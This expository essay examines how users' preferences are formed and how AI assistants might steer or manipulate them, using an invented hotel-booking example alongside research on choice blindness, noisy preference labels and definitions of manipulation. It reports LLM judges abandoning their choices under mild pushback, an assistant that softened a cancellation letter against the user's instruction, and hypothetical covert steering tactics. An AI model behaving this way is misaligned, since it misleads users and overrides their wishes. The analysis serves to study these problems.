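A careful user would approve nearly all commands if nearly all of them were harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself make approvals meaningless. To find out how careful people are, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

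This experiment comes close to measuring how often people approve something they don't want, a figure that was invented for the pool example. Presumably nobody wanted the dangerous command, yet 86 percent of people approved it. The approval rate for ordinary prompts was 97 percent, only about 1.1 times as high, so an approval hardly distinguishes a command the user would want from one she wouldn't. The two figures come from different groups, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, where they might have paid more attention. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing permission prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Still, low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline over a session, since the stakes were the same throughout.

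Choosing a holiday is more interesting than approving file operations, so Ana's situation is probably closer to that of a user reviewing a plan. Users reject plans so often that a yes to a plan is likely to be stronger evidence of what the user wants than a yes to a prompt to approve a file operation. But a plan contains many requirements, and a user who approves it may have looked closely at only a few.

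### Choice blindness

In all these experiments, people at least approved what was in front of them. Psychologists have also tested what happens when people believe they chose something they had turned down. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had people choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly switched the photographs before asking for reasons. People noticed only 13 percent of the switches and confidently justified choices they had never made. The researchers called this *choice blindness*. In later work on moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes at the time.

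Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with annotators, the people who choose between AI answers to produce training data for preference models. Fifty annotators recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one in each pair. After ten of these choices, a new page showed one of the two answers and asked the annotator to justify choosing it. In six cases this was the answer they had picked. In the other four it was the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. The answers had no labels, and the page didn't show them side by side.

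Annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 annotators never objected. When asked why people call Lucifer the morning star, one annotator chose an answer that explained the link with Venus. The justification page instead showed an answer stating that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The annotator praised it for its "specific and accurate information".

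The 91 percent counts people who didn't object, which is not quite the same as people who didn't notice. A justification counted as a detection only if it explicitly stated that this wasn't the answer the annotator had picked, so criticising the swapped answer wasn't enough. Language models, with some manual checking, then sorted the justifications by content:

- 18 objected to the swap
- 69 gave reasons that fitted the answer the annotator had originally picked
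- 42 gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer
- 71 were too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it"

In about one swap in five, the annotator clearly defended the answer they had rejected. In about one in three, they seem to have had their original choice in mind. Nine people never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Paid workers may well ignore what looks like a technical fault. Wu argues that this makes no difference to training, because annotation platforms record only the choices, whether or not the annotator noticed the swap. But it does affect what we can infer from a person's silence, because someone who notices a mistake and says nothing hasn't changed her mind.

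### Language models as judges

Developers often replace human annotators with language models, which are cheaper, so Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. Each model chose one answer from each pair and gave a reason. Wu then calmly told the model that it had chosen the other answer and asked what made that answer stronger.

Nine of the fifteen models almost always corrected the false attribution, accepting it in at most 1.5 percent of cases. The other six accepted it in 4 to 33 percent. The models did much better than the annotators, but they had the advantage that their earlier choice and reasons were still in the text they were processing. When the first reply contained only the choice and no reason, four models accepted the false attribution significantly more often, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Six models still caught almost every false attribution.

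The models gave in to mild pressure far more often than they accepted false attributions. In another version, the message stated the model's choice correctly but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. The thirteen models with valid results for this version gave in at a median rate of 91.4 percent. A model could thus keep an accurate record of its choice and still abandon it as soon as someone disagreed. The models also accepted false attributions more often when their original preference was weak. All fifteen models are from older generations, and newer ones may do better.

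### How many wrong labels training can absorb

Wu's third experiment asked what happens to a preference model when some of the choices it learns from are wrong. Wu took a public dataset of about 161,000 choices between answers, reversed a random share of them, and trained two fairly small preference models on the result. One had 86 million parameters and the other 2 billion. The standard test of a preference model is how often it gives the higher score to the answer that people chose, in pairs it hasn't seen before. For the smaller model, that accuracy fell as follows:

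| Choices reversed | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Wu also measured how much higher the chosen answer scored than the rejected one, on average. This gap had already halved when 16 percent of the choices were wrong for the smaller model and 33 percent for the larger one. A developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice the drop.

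Random errors shrink the lead even when the model still ranks the answers correctly. Suppose people prefer answer *a* to answer *b* 90 percent of the time. In the common formula for preference models, that corresponds to a lead of 2.2. If 20 percent of the choices are reversed at random, *a* wins in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent of the data, which corresponds to a lead of 1.05. The lead has roughly halved, but *a* is still ahead, which is partly why accuracy holds up.

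Other results are more worrying. With 10 percent of the choices reversed, the smaller model ranked 11 percent of the test pairs differently, even though its accuracy barely changed. Reversing the closest 30 percent of choices nearly destroyed what both models had learned, while reversing the clearest 30 percent did much less damage. People are probably also most open to influence on close calls, so errors in real data may do more harm than random ones.

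Wu then used the preference models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more choices Wu had reversed, the less the picks improved on a random answer, as measured by a model trained on the original data. With half the choices reversed, which leaves no information in them, the improvement disappeared. But the scores from the model trained on those choices still rose as the number of candidates grew, so anyone relying on them would have thought the selection was working.

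The annotators in the experiment had already made their choices when the page swapped in the wrong answer, so 91 percent is not an error rate for training data. Nobody knows how many choices in real datasets are as unstable as the swaps suggest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences (2026)* cites a classic survey study by Converse in which many people who answered the same question months apart gave essentially random answers. But it also argues that annotators probably have stable preferences in many comparisons, particularly when one answer is clearly better.

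### A swap is not a suggestion

An annotator in Wu's study had rejected an answer and then read a false statement that she had chosen it. Ana, by contrast, hadn't rejected a spa hotel when the assistant openly suggested one, and she said yes. She may have had no preference beforehand, in which case the assistant had nothing to overrule. She is also paying for the weekend, whereas the annotators had little reason to care which answer won. The high rate of unchallenged swaps therefore can't be assumed to apply to accepted suggestions.

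In both cases, though, people can readily explain a choice whether or not it was theirs. If someone asks Ana why she wanted a spa hotel, she may reply that her parents work hard and deserve some rest. That could be a good reason, but it doesn't show that she had it before the assistant mentioned the spa. In Wu's study, the reasons annotators gave after unnoticed swaps were as long as those they gave for their actual choices and took about as much time to write.

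Swaps are more like faulty records than like suggestions. If Ana reads a memory note that describes her past choices slightly inaccurately, such as "user prefers spa hotels", she may accept it and even explain it.

An assistant can also replace the work a user asked for with something else. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) describes an experiment with 360 participants on assistants that use what they have learned about a user to override a new instruction. In one condition, the instruction was to write a cancellation letter, but the assistant wrote one that only asked for a suspension. Three quarters of the participants in that condition sent it, and eleven of those who did still said afterwards that they intended to cancel. The experiment had supplied the instruction to cancel, so participants had less reason to defend it than if it had been their own decision. Researchers can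 detect this kind of mismatch by comparing the letter with what the sender says she wanted. But if reading the letter had changed her stated intention to suspension, they would have found no mismatch.

### Changing the answers on purpose

If the way of asking changes the answer, designers can also use this deliberately. A preference model contains an assumption about how people choose. If people choose differently, the conclusions drawn from their choices will be wrong. The usual remedy is to find a better assumption. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to choose in line with the existing assumption.

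Their participants learned a simple driving game in which every move costs 1 point, a coin earns 1 point and reaching the goal earns 50. They then compared pairs of short clips and picked the one they preferred. There are at least two sensible ways to do this. One is to add up the points earned in each clip, which the researchers call the *partial return*. The other is to ask how much each clip falls short of the best possible play, called its *regret*:

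regret = Σ (*V*\*(*s*) − *Q*\*(*s*, *a*))

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most points the driver can still earn from position *s*, and *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) is the most the driver can earn from *s* if the next move is *a*, including the points for that move. The sum is over all the moves in the clip.

Points and regret can rank two clips differently. In an invented example, a car starts five moves from the goal, so the most it can earn is 50 − 5 = 45. In clip A, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins. It earns −1 in the clip and is now eight moves from the goal, so it can finish with at most 41, and its regret is 4. In clip B, it makes three moves straight towards the goal, earning −3 with a regret of 0. A model that assumes people add up points predicts that they will prefer A with probability σ(2), or 88 percent. A model that assumes they judge how well the car is driven predicts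 that they will prefer B with probability σ(4), or 98 percent. If the first model learns from people who judge the driving, it will wrongly attribute to them a dislike of coins or some other odd taste.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of influencing the choices:

- Showing people the partial return or the regret of each clip moved their choices clearly towards whichever number they saw. Each group had about 40 people. This wouldn't work in practice, because it requires knowing in advance what people value.
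- Training people to calculate one of the two numbers also worked, with ten people per group. In a separate follow-up experiment, people went through the same training and then judged clips from a different game. There, only the training in partial return had a clear effect on their choices. The researchers suspect that calculating regret in a new game was too tiring.
- Changing only the question had a smaller effect, with nine people per group. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", some people were asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and others which reflected better decision-making. Only the question about immediate outcomes made a statistically significant difference.

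In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage one way of choosing produced a significant shift towards another, so designers can't be sure that a new wording will have the effect they intend. Most of the interventions helped the preference models learn what the game rewards, but training people to add up points made learning worse when the clips came from the game those people had trained on.

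The researchers describe this as changing how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. That description is reasonable for their game, since the participants had learned the scoring rules and the researchers could check what the model learned against those rules. It also means that the same person, with the same goal, can give opposite answers to two fair questions about the same pair of clips. If an assistant stops asking Ana which hotel she prefers for a weekend away and asks which one her parents would remember longest, her answer may change, and there are no scoring rules to check it against.

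## Finding, forming and being given a preference

When Ana said yes to the spa hotel, any of three things may have happened. She may have recognised something she already wanted, because her parents have talked about a spa for years and the suggestion reminded her. She may have formed a new preference, because she had never thought about what sort of hotel would suit them until she heard about warm pools and realised they would help her father's back. Or she may have adopted the assistant's idea because it came first and sounded pleasant, in which case she would have accepted a wine region just as readily.

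These cases differ in what Ana would have done if the conversation had gone another way. If she already wanted a spa, she would have turned down wine and museums whatever order the options came in. If she was thinking of her father's back, another fair description of the same hotels should have led her to the same choice. If she simply accepted the suggestion, she would have accepted a different one had it come first. A log records only the conversation that took place, so all three cases can look identical in it.

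*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) sorts such cases by how much the user's standard of success changes. Conversation can reveal a standard she already had, refine a vague one without changing its direction, or create a new one. The last category includes both the Ana who thought about her father's back and the Ana who took the first thing offered, but the difference between them matters most in deciding whose preference it is.

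### Bets that people rank both ways

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic reviewed about two decades of evidence and concluded that people often answer a question with a *constructed preference*, one they form while answering and did not have before. This evidence goes against economists' traditional assumption that people already have a ranking of their options and that any fair way of asking will bring out the same ranking.

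Much of his evidence comes from gambling. In one experiment, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, people considered two bets:

- a safe bet, with 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 in 12 of losing 24
- a long shot, with 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 in 12 of losing 5

People first chose between two bets, a safe one and a long shot, that both paid 9 chips on average. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. About half chose the safe bet, but 87 percent of those who did then put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to their chances. In line with this, such reversals fell from 41 to 24 percent when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money.

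People who put a higher price on one bet but prefer to play another can lose money indefinitely if they stick to both answers. In an invented example, a gambler values the long shot at 14 chips and the safe bet at 10, but would rather play the safe bet. Someone sells her the long shot for 14, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for 10. She has lost four chips without playing either bet.

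The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit these findings but reproduced them. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Ana, by contrast, plans a weekend for her parents perhaps once a year and faces no penalty for inconsistent tastes.

Fischhoff (1991) and Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998) also argued that people construct preferences from what they encounter and learn along the way. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) turns that idea into a test for AI assistants, described below.

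### Coherent arbitrariness

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, found that people's answers can be orderly even when they make up their preferences on the spot.

The researchers showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. They asked each student whether they would buy the product for the dollar amount formed by the last two digits of their social security number, then asked for the most they would pay. The students knew that either answer could decide a real purchase. Those whose digits fell in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. But more than 95 percent of the students priced the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so they knew which they valued more even though they didn't know what either was worth to them.

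One objection is that people can't easily tell how much they will enjoy a keyboard. In the next experiment, 132 participants therefore heard an unpleasant noise for 30 seconds before saying how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered a hypothetical offer of 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Everyone asked for more money for longer noises, in similar proportions, and the gap between the groups didn't close over nine rounds. An auction in another experiment didn't remove the gap either. Bids within each group moved closer together, but everyone in a group had started from the same arbitrary figure. The effect also appeared without money. When people were asked to trade minutes of noise against a drink of Gatorade and vinegar, they accepted 82 seconds of noise on average if the first question had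 mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three.

Ariely and colleagues call this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. The first answer is partly arbitrary, but later answers follow it as a precedent. Anyone who saw only the later answers would conclude that the person had a clear preference from the start. Ana could have chosen her four spa hotels this way, with an accidental first choice followed by three sensible decisions to stay consistent with it. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by the same researchers, reports that people who have sampled an experience sometimes can't tell whether it is good or bad.

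Researchers dispute how large these effects are. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that arbitrary numbers reliably sway people's estimates of facts, but that results for preferences have been inconsistent. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, argued instead that one much-noticed failure to replicate the original study was consistent with it. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported.

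So the threefold effect in the keyboard example is probably not typical, but the warning about consistency doesn't depend on the size of the effect. As Ariely and colleagues point out, the economist Gary Becker observed in 1962 that even shoppers who chose at random within their budgets would buy less of a product when its price rose. Orderly choices are therefore not enough to show that people have settled preferences.

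### Is there anything to distort?

Someone who builds shopping assistants could draw a convenient conclusion from all this:

1. People often have no preference about an option until someone asks, and construct one while answering.
2. An influence distorts a preference only if it moves the person away from what she genuinely prefers.
3. Where no preference existed beforehand, there was nothing to move her away from.
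4. So an assistant that makes suggestions to such a person can't distort her preferences. It can only help to create them.

The first premise is true of some preferences and false of others. The business students had no firm price for a keyboard but did have a firm ranking. In another of the noise experiments, the arbitrary number changed what people charged for the noise but had no detectable effect on how annoying they ranked it compared with a missed bus or a blood test. Ana already knew, before talking to any assistant, that she had 600 euros and that her father can't stand early trains. Whether a requirement existed beforehand has to be checked case by case. A user's hesitation doesn't prove that the requirement is new, since she may be looking for the words.

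The second premise is too narrow. A jury has no verdict before the trial, but someone who hides evidence from it still corrupts the verdict. Similarly, Ana can construct a preference from accurate facts about several hotels or from a glowing account of one, and we can call one process better than the other without assuming she had a preference beforehand. Ariely and colleagues make a similar point when they ask how a price that follows someone's social security number could reveal a true preference. The number gave the students no reason to want the keyboard more.

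As for the third premise, a person with no preference between two options still has other preferences. The gambler who lost four chips had no stable ranking of the bets, but she preferred more money to less. Ana may have no view on spas, but she cares about money and her parents' comfort, and a badly constructed preference can leave her with less money and her parents less comfortable.

The argument still holds in some cases. If Ana knows the relevant facts, has no earlier wish, and would do equally well with a spa or a wine region, then neither choice is the real one and the assistant does her no wrong by mentioning the spa. Many small decisions are probably like this. But an assistant that relies on the argument has to check that these conditions are met.

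### Questions, examples and explanations

If people can construct preferences well or badly, an assistant might help by teaching them what they need to know. Saracay and colleagues give the example of a beginner buying hiking boots. She can state her size and budget, but she can't answer a question about lug depth (how far the treads stick out of the sole) if she has never heard of it.

Their model of such a user is called CoPref, for co-constructed preferences. The user has a target item *x*\*, such as one particular pair of boots, and for each feature *f* she prefers whatever value the target has, written φ*f*(*x*\*). At turn *t* of the conversation, however, she has formed preferences about only some of the features. This set is her *preference state* *S*t. It grows when the assistant brings up a feature in a way that suits it:

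- *Search features*, such as price, need only a question.
- *Experience features* need an example, because the user knows what she likes only when she sees it.
- *Credence features* need an explanation. Few shoppers can choose between viscose and lyocell without learning how the two fabrics differ.

To check this against real people, the researchers asked 25 participants to imagine buying a sweater, then asked each of them ten questions about features such as neckline and material. Participants could answer straight away or ask for examples or a technical explanation. All of them asked for help at least once. They differed in which features they found easy or hard, except for gender, which everybody treated alike. Participants went on to state a preference in 85 percent of cases after seeing examples and in 75 percent after getting an explanation.

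Saracay and colleagues count any answer that wasn't blank as an "unlocked" preference, a word that suggests the preference was there all along. A person who looks at three necklines and types "the V-neck, I guess" would count. Survey respondents give opinions even on laws they can hardly have heard of, so an answer is weak evidence that the person already had a preference. The two percentages also can't show whether different examples would have produced different answers, which one would need to know to tell forming a preference from being given one.

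### A shopper with a fixed target

CoShop, the accompanying benchmark, tests AI assistants on 300 simulated CoPref users shopping for clothes, films or books. Each user's target is an item that a real person bought or rated highly. The assistant has up to five turns of conversation, then searches a catalogue and recommends five items. The user picks one based only on the preferences formed by then, and the assistant succeeds if that user picks the target.

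Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3 percent of the time when it received all the user's preferences at the start, and 27.6 percent of the time when it had to talk to a CoPref user. Part of such a drop comes from having to ask at all. GPT-5.2, also since overtaken by newer models, scored 57.0 percent with users who could answer any question and 27.7 percent with users who also needed examples and explanations. None of the five models tested volunteered explanations of technical features. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 asked users to confirm something they had already said. When the researchers replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions of items with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36 to 46 percent, so telling people more about the items helps.

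The exact size of the drop depends on how the benchmark decides what a user doesn't know. It uses purchase histories, and treats features that are rare in the catalogue, or that the person seldom chose, as credence features. As a result, all 100 simulated readers need an explanation before they can have a preference about a book's author, and all 100 simulated clothes shoppers need one before they can care whether a garment is vegan, although real readers and vegans have these preferences without one.

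The fixed target is a more serious limitation for the question of whose preference it is, and Montazeralghaem's simulated film viewers shared it. Suppose Ana were a CoPref user whose target is a guesthouse without a spa. If the assistant showed her a spa hotel, she would become aware of spas and find that she didn't want one, however enthusiastic the description. The real Ana might well be persuaded. A slanted final report can mislead a simulated user into picking the wrong item, which loses the assistant the point, but nothing the assistant says can change which item is right. CoPref can therefore represent a user who learns too little about what she wants, but not one whom the assistant has steered into wanting something else.

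*ACCORD* (2026), a benchmark for shopping and travel, has the same gap. It includes *triggered preferences*, which a user forms only when the assistant mentions something relevant. For instance, a runner who has never heard of carbon-fibre plates learns that a certain shoe has one and realises she wants it. The models had the most trouble with these preferences and with wishes that no available product could meet. But the designers worked backwards from a chosen product, so a triggered preference always points towards the right purchase. An assistant trained on such a test would learn to bring up attractive extras, though in a real shop an extra like the plate might mainly make the purchase more expensive.

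### What 400 feed designers preferred

Real people can change their minds, so a study of them could in principle detect steering. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, 400 participants each described a social media feed they would like. A language model then interviewed half of them about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. The other half wrote a second description by hand, with written advice on the same points. Everyone then saw two feeds side by side, one built from the first description and one from the second, and rated 20 posts from each.

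| | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| after an interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| after written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The comparison group shows that a second attempt with good advice wasn't enough, so something about the interview helped. But the interviewer both asked questions and offered ideas, and participants often echoed its suggestions or even pasted them into their answers.

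The published examples seem to include both discovery and influence. One participant wanted news about "my community", and the interviewer asked which region that meant. The participant answered north-east Ohio, a fact the interviewer could hardly have planted. Another wanted posts about the Buffalo Bills and the Seattle Mariners. The interviewer asked whether updates should be strictly factual or whether some fan excitement was all right, and mentioned that "no preference" was an acceptable answer. The participant chose "factual", marked it as essential, and got a feed that excluded opinion and banter. This fan may always have disliked banter, or the question may have turned a mild leaning into a rule. The participant later praised the feed for having more exact information and less opinion, which is consistent with either explanation.

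A preference for the second feed can't distinguish between them, because people gave their ratings after the interview, as in the GATE experiments. They may also have guessed which feed came from the interview and favoured it because they had put more work into it.

One result does suggest that the interview changed people's standards. Everyone wrote the first description before the random split, so the feeds built from those descriptions should have been equally good in both groups. Yet interviewed participants rated the posts in them lower. The researchers think the interview made participants reflect more deeply on what they wanted and so become more exacting. That is plausible, though the posts may also have looked worse beside a better second feed. Average ratings fell here, whereas the GATE interviews hadn't shifted average verdicts. Some of the 48 percent may therefore have preferred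 the new feed partly because the interview made them like the old one less.

The researchers acknowledge that suggestions shape preferences as well as help people express them, and that people sometimes answer questions they don't feel strongly about. They recommend presenting suggestions as provisional. Their study lasted a single session, so it can't show whether the fan still wanted a feed without banter a month later.

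### When the order of suggestions matters

If some users adopt whichever suggestion comes first, the order of an assistant's suggestions should affect what they choose. In an invented example, an assistant describes a spa, a wine region and a museum town to 1,000 people. Of these, 300 already want a spa, 200 have no preference at first but choose the museum town after hearing about all three, and 500 take whichever suggestion comes first. If the spa comes first, 800 people choose it, compared with 300 if the wine region comes first. The difference of 500 is the number of people who adopted the first suggestion, though it doesn't show which people they were.

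The example assumes that everyone hears all three descriptions. If the assistant stops at the first yes, the 200 may agree to the spa before it mentions museums. In that case, the assistant has given them a preference when they could have formed their own.

Fourati and colleagues propose that something like this happens over whole conversations. If a conversation only uncovers what the user wanted from the start, her final goal should be largely predictable from her first description of it. If conversation helps to make the goal, the final goal may depend on everything that happened on the way, so that two people who start with similar wishes and see different drafts end up wanting different things. They write this as

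*G*(*t*+1) = Φ(*H*t)

where *G* is the user's goal, *H*t is the history of the conversation up to turn *t*, and Φ is whatever process turns that history into the next goal. The formula leaves Φ open, so it describes the idea without predicting how strong the effect is.

This is a hypothesis, and they report no experiment on it. They suggest following experts who design a chart with an AI assistant to see whether the experts' standards for a good chart change along with the drafts. Even a clear change would be hard to interpret, since people also change their minds for ordinary reasons or find better words for what they meant all along.

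The nearest evidence comes from another of the noise experiments by Ariely and colleagues. Forty-four students heard three different unpleasant sounds. Before pricing each one, they considered a hypothetical payment. One group considered payments of 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered them in reverse order. By the third sound, both groups had seen the same three figures, but the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average and the group that started at 90 asked for 63. The first figure outweighed the most recent one. If the students had treated the figures as information about what the sounds were worth, the order shouldn't have mattered.

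This is a small study about prices, and it doesn't show that order can change a person's goals. When the students then chose between the sound and a painful squeeze of the finger, the order of the figures made no clear difference. Order may have just as little effect on a choice between a spa and a wine region. It probably has more effect on the numbers in Ana's specification. If the assistant had asked whether 900 euros would be too much before she named a budget, the figure on the first line of her list might not have been 600.

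Fourati and colleagues accept a sceptic's reply that, in some cases, the goal was there from the start and the conversation merely uncovered it. They find this less convincing when the user's standard changes, as with a designer who starts out wanting elegance and, after seeing several drafts, decides that accessibility matters more. They also consider an assistant that can predict which goal the user will end up with. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a modern coffee shop. The assistant predicts that after a dozen drafts she would prefer a cosy neighbourhood café, so it shows her the café at once. She may reject it because she hasn't made the comparisons that would have won her over. The assistant could persuade her with an explanation, but the explanation would then replace the drafts, and the assistant would still have helped to form her goal.

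On this view, some influence is unavoidable whenever people work out what they want in conversation, and it becomes manipulation when it undermines their ability to notice, question or redirect it. Fourati and colleagues also warn of what they call *target collapse*, in which an assistant keeps presenting the same few options and its users' goals become more alike. If an assistant always lists the spa first, the 500 people in the invented example who would have accepted anything will all go to spas, and the next assistant trained on their bookings will treat spas as what people want.

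## When a suggestion is manipulation

An assistant that helps Ana choose a hotel can't avoid *steering* her, meaning that it influences which option she ends up with. Roughly speaking, steering becomes *manipulation* when it works by getting round her judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers have tried to make this more exact in several ways, and their definitions conflict over cases that could easily come up when planning a weekend away. Here are six ways Ana might arrive at the spa hotel:

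- Honest suggestion: Ana has mentioned her father's bad back, so the assistant proposes a spa with warm pools and gives the price.
- Missing option: The assistant lists three hotels costing between 450 and 590 euros, including the spa, and leaves out a quiet guesthouse for 280.
- Leading question: It asks, "Don't your parents deserve some pampering after all they've done for you?"
- Hidden payment: It puts the spa hotel first because the hotel pays for that position, and doesn't tell her.
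- Flattery: It tells Ana how thoughtful she is and what good taste she has, then offers the spa.
- True explanation: Ana is leaning towards the wine region. The assistant points out that the hotel there has forty steps and no lift, and she switches to the spa.

### Bypassing reason

The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason is hard to turn into a definition, as the philosopher Robert Noggle shows in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised 2026). Taken literally, it covers only influences that leave no room for thought, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. Noggle lists ten everyday tactics, such as guilt trips, nagging and exaggeration, and none of them completely shuts down a person's thinking. A looser version counts every non-rational influence as manipulation, but this includes dressing up for a job interview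 and showing people frightening pictures about smoking. We could reply that some appeals to emotion are reasonable, but then we need to know which ones, and that is close to the original question.

In *Defining Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) considers eight definitions and suggests that the last may be the best available for law and policy. Under this definition, manipulation is influence that aims to affect thought or action, involves no lies or deception, and "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". He admits that this is slightly too broad, since talking down to people is also disrespectful, and that it leaves out some kinds of manipulation.

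Sunstein's examples apply to two lines of Ana's specification. He counts it as manipulation when a salesperson mentions a high number to get a customer to pay more for a car. An assistant that asked Ana whether 900 euros would be too much, in order to raise her budget, would be doing the same. He accepts defaults if nobody hides anything and people can easily opt out. "Four stars" fails that test if Ana never saw it, because she can't opt out of something she doesn't know about.

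### Trickery

Noggle proposed a different account in 1996. He argued that there are standards for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that a manipulator tries to make another person fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if too much of it goes to something unimportant. This explains how someone can manipulate with only true statements. If the assistant describes the spa's pools at length and barely mentions the main road outside, Ana believes nothing false, but she pays too much attention to the pools and too little to the road.

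Defenders of this account disagree about who sets the standard. Some hold that the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty. Others apply an objective standard, under which an assistant that sincerely overrates the spa could still be manipulating Ana. The philosopher Anne Barnhill adds that the influence must typically work against the person's interests. Sunstein objects that a dealer can manipulate someone into buying a car she ends up enjoying.

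The trickery account does not easily cover nagging and emotional blackmail. Someone who gives in to a nagging friend may understand the situation accurately and want the nagging to stop.

### Pressure

In a book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a patient who takes a drug because the doctor will be upset if he doesn't. The doctor hasn't convinced him that the drug is a good idea or forced him to take it. They count such cases, which fall between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation, since misdirection, for instance, doesn't require pressure.

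An assistant can't do much to punish Ana for refusing, but it can make refusing uncomfortable. If she says no to the question about pampering, she seems to be saying her parents don't deserve any.

Defining manipulation as trickery or pressure doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle has recently argued that both work by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets people to act against their better judgement. Another philosopher, Shlomo Cohen, thinks that no exact definition is possible and that cases of manipulation only resemble each other to varying degrees.

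### Hidden influence

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. Covertness matters because people can allow for influences they know about. If Ana knows that the hotel paid to come first, she can take the recommendation less seriously.

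Nutrition labels aren't manipulative on this account, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is. It may still be justified. One objection is that guilt trips and nagging seem manipulative even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are failed attempts at hidden influence, and hold that strictly speaking nobody has manipulated a person who sees what is going on. Other philosophers require only that the manipulator's intention be hidden, but a teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't hide their intention either.

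### Six verdicts on the spa hotel

For Ana's six conversations, the accounts give roughly these verdicts:

| | Disrespect for reflection (Sunstein) | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest suggestion | no | no | no | no |
| missing option | yes, if deliberate | yes, if deliberate | no | yes, if deliberate |
| leading question | probably | if the guilt is out of place | slight | no, if she sees what it is doing |
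| hidden payment | yes | yes | no | yes |
| flattery | depends on how it works | if insincere | slight, if any | only if she doesn't see through it |
| true explanation | no | no | no | no |

The accounts agree about the honest suggestion and the true explanation, but truth alone doesn't make an explanation acceptable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, give the example of someone who tries to keep you off a plane by telling you about real recent crashes. If the assistant mentions the forty steps at the wine hotel but not the thirty at the spa, its explanation is still true, but it distorts Ana's comparison.

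The accounts disagree most about the leading question. Ana can see that it appeals to her guilt, so on the hidden-influence account it is at most a failed attempt to manipulate her. Whether it is trickery depends on whether guilt is appropriate. Sunstein describes a girl who cries because her mother won't come to her school play. If her tears are sincere, the mother learns something she ought to consider. But the assistant doesn't know whether Ana's parents feel neglected, so its question gives her no such information.

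The accounts can agree that something is wrong but classify it differently. A list that Ana wrongly takes to be complete is close to what Sunstein calls deception, like advertising a flight for $199 when fees bring it to $299. His preferred definition separates deception from manipulation, while Susser and colleagues treat deception as a form of manipulation. The hidden payment is harder to judge if the spa is also the best hotel for Ana's parents. She is then wrong about why it came first but loses nothing by choosing it, and on Barnhill's account this may not be manipulation.

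A designer can't justify the hidden payment by pointing out that some hotel has to come first. Every list has an order, but that doesn't justify choosing the order to exploit people who take the first item. Noggle has a good analogy for this kind of argument. Passengers on a crowded underground train inevitably bump into each other, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes.

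Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, what exactly is wrong with something matters more than whether it fits a definition of manipulation. Knowing what is wrong is probably more useful to people who build assistants, because different problems need different remedies. They can address a hidden payment by disclosing it, a missing option by searching more widely, and a question that plays on guilt by rewording it.

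### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

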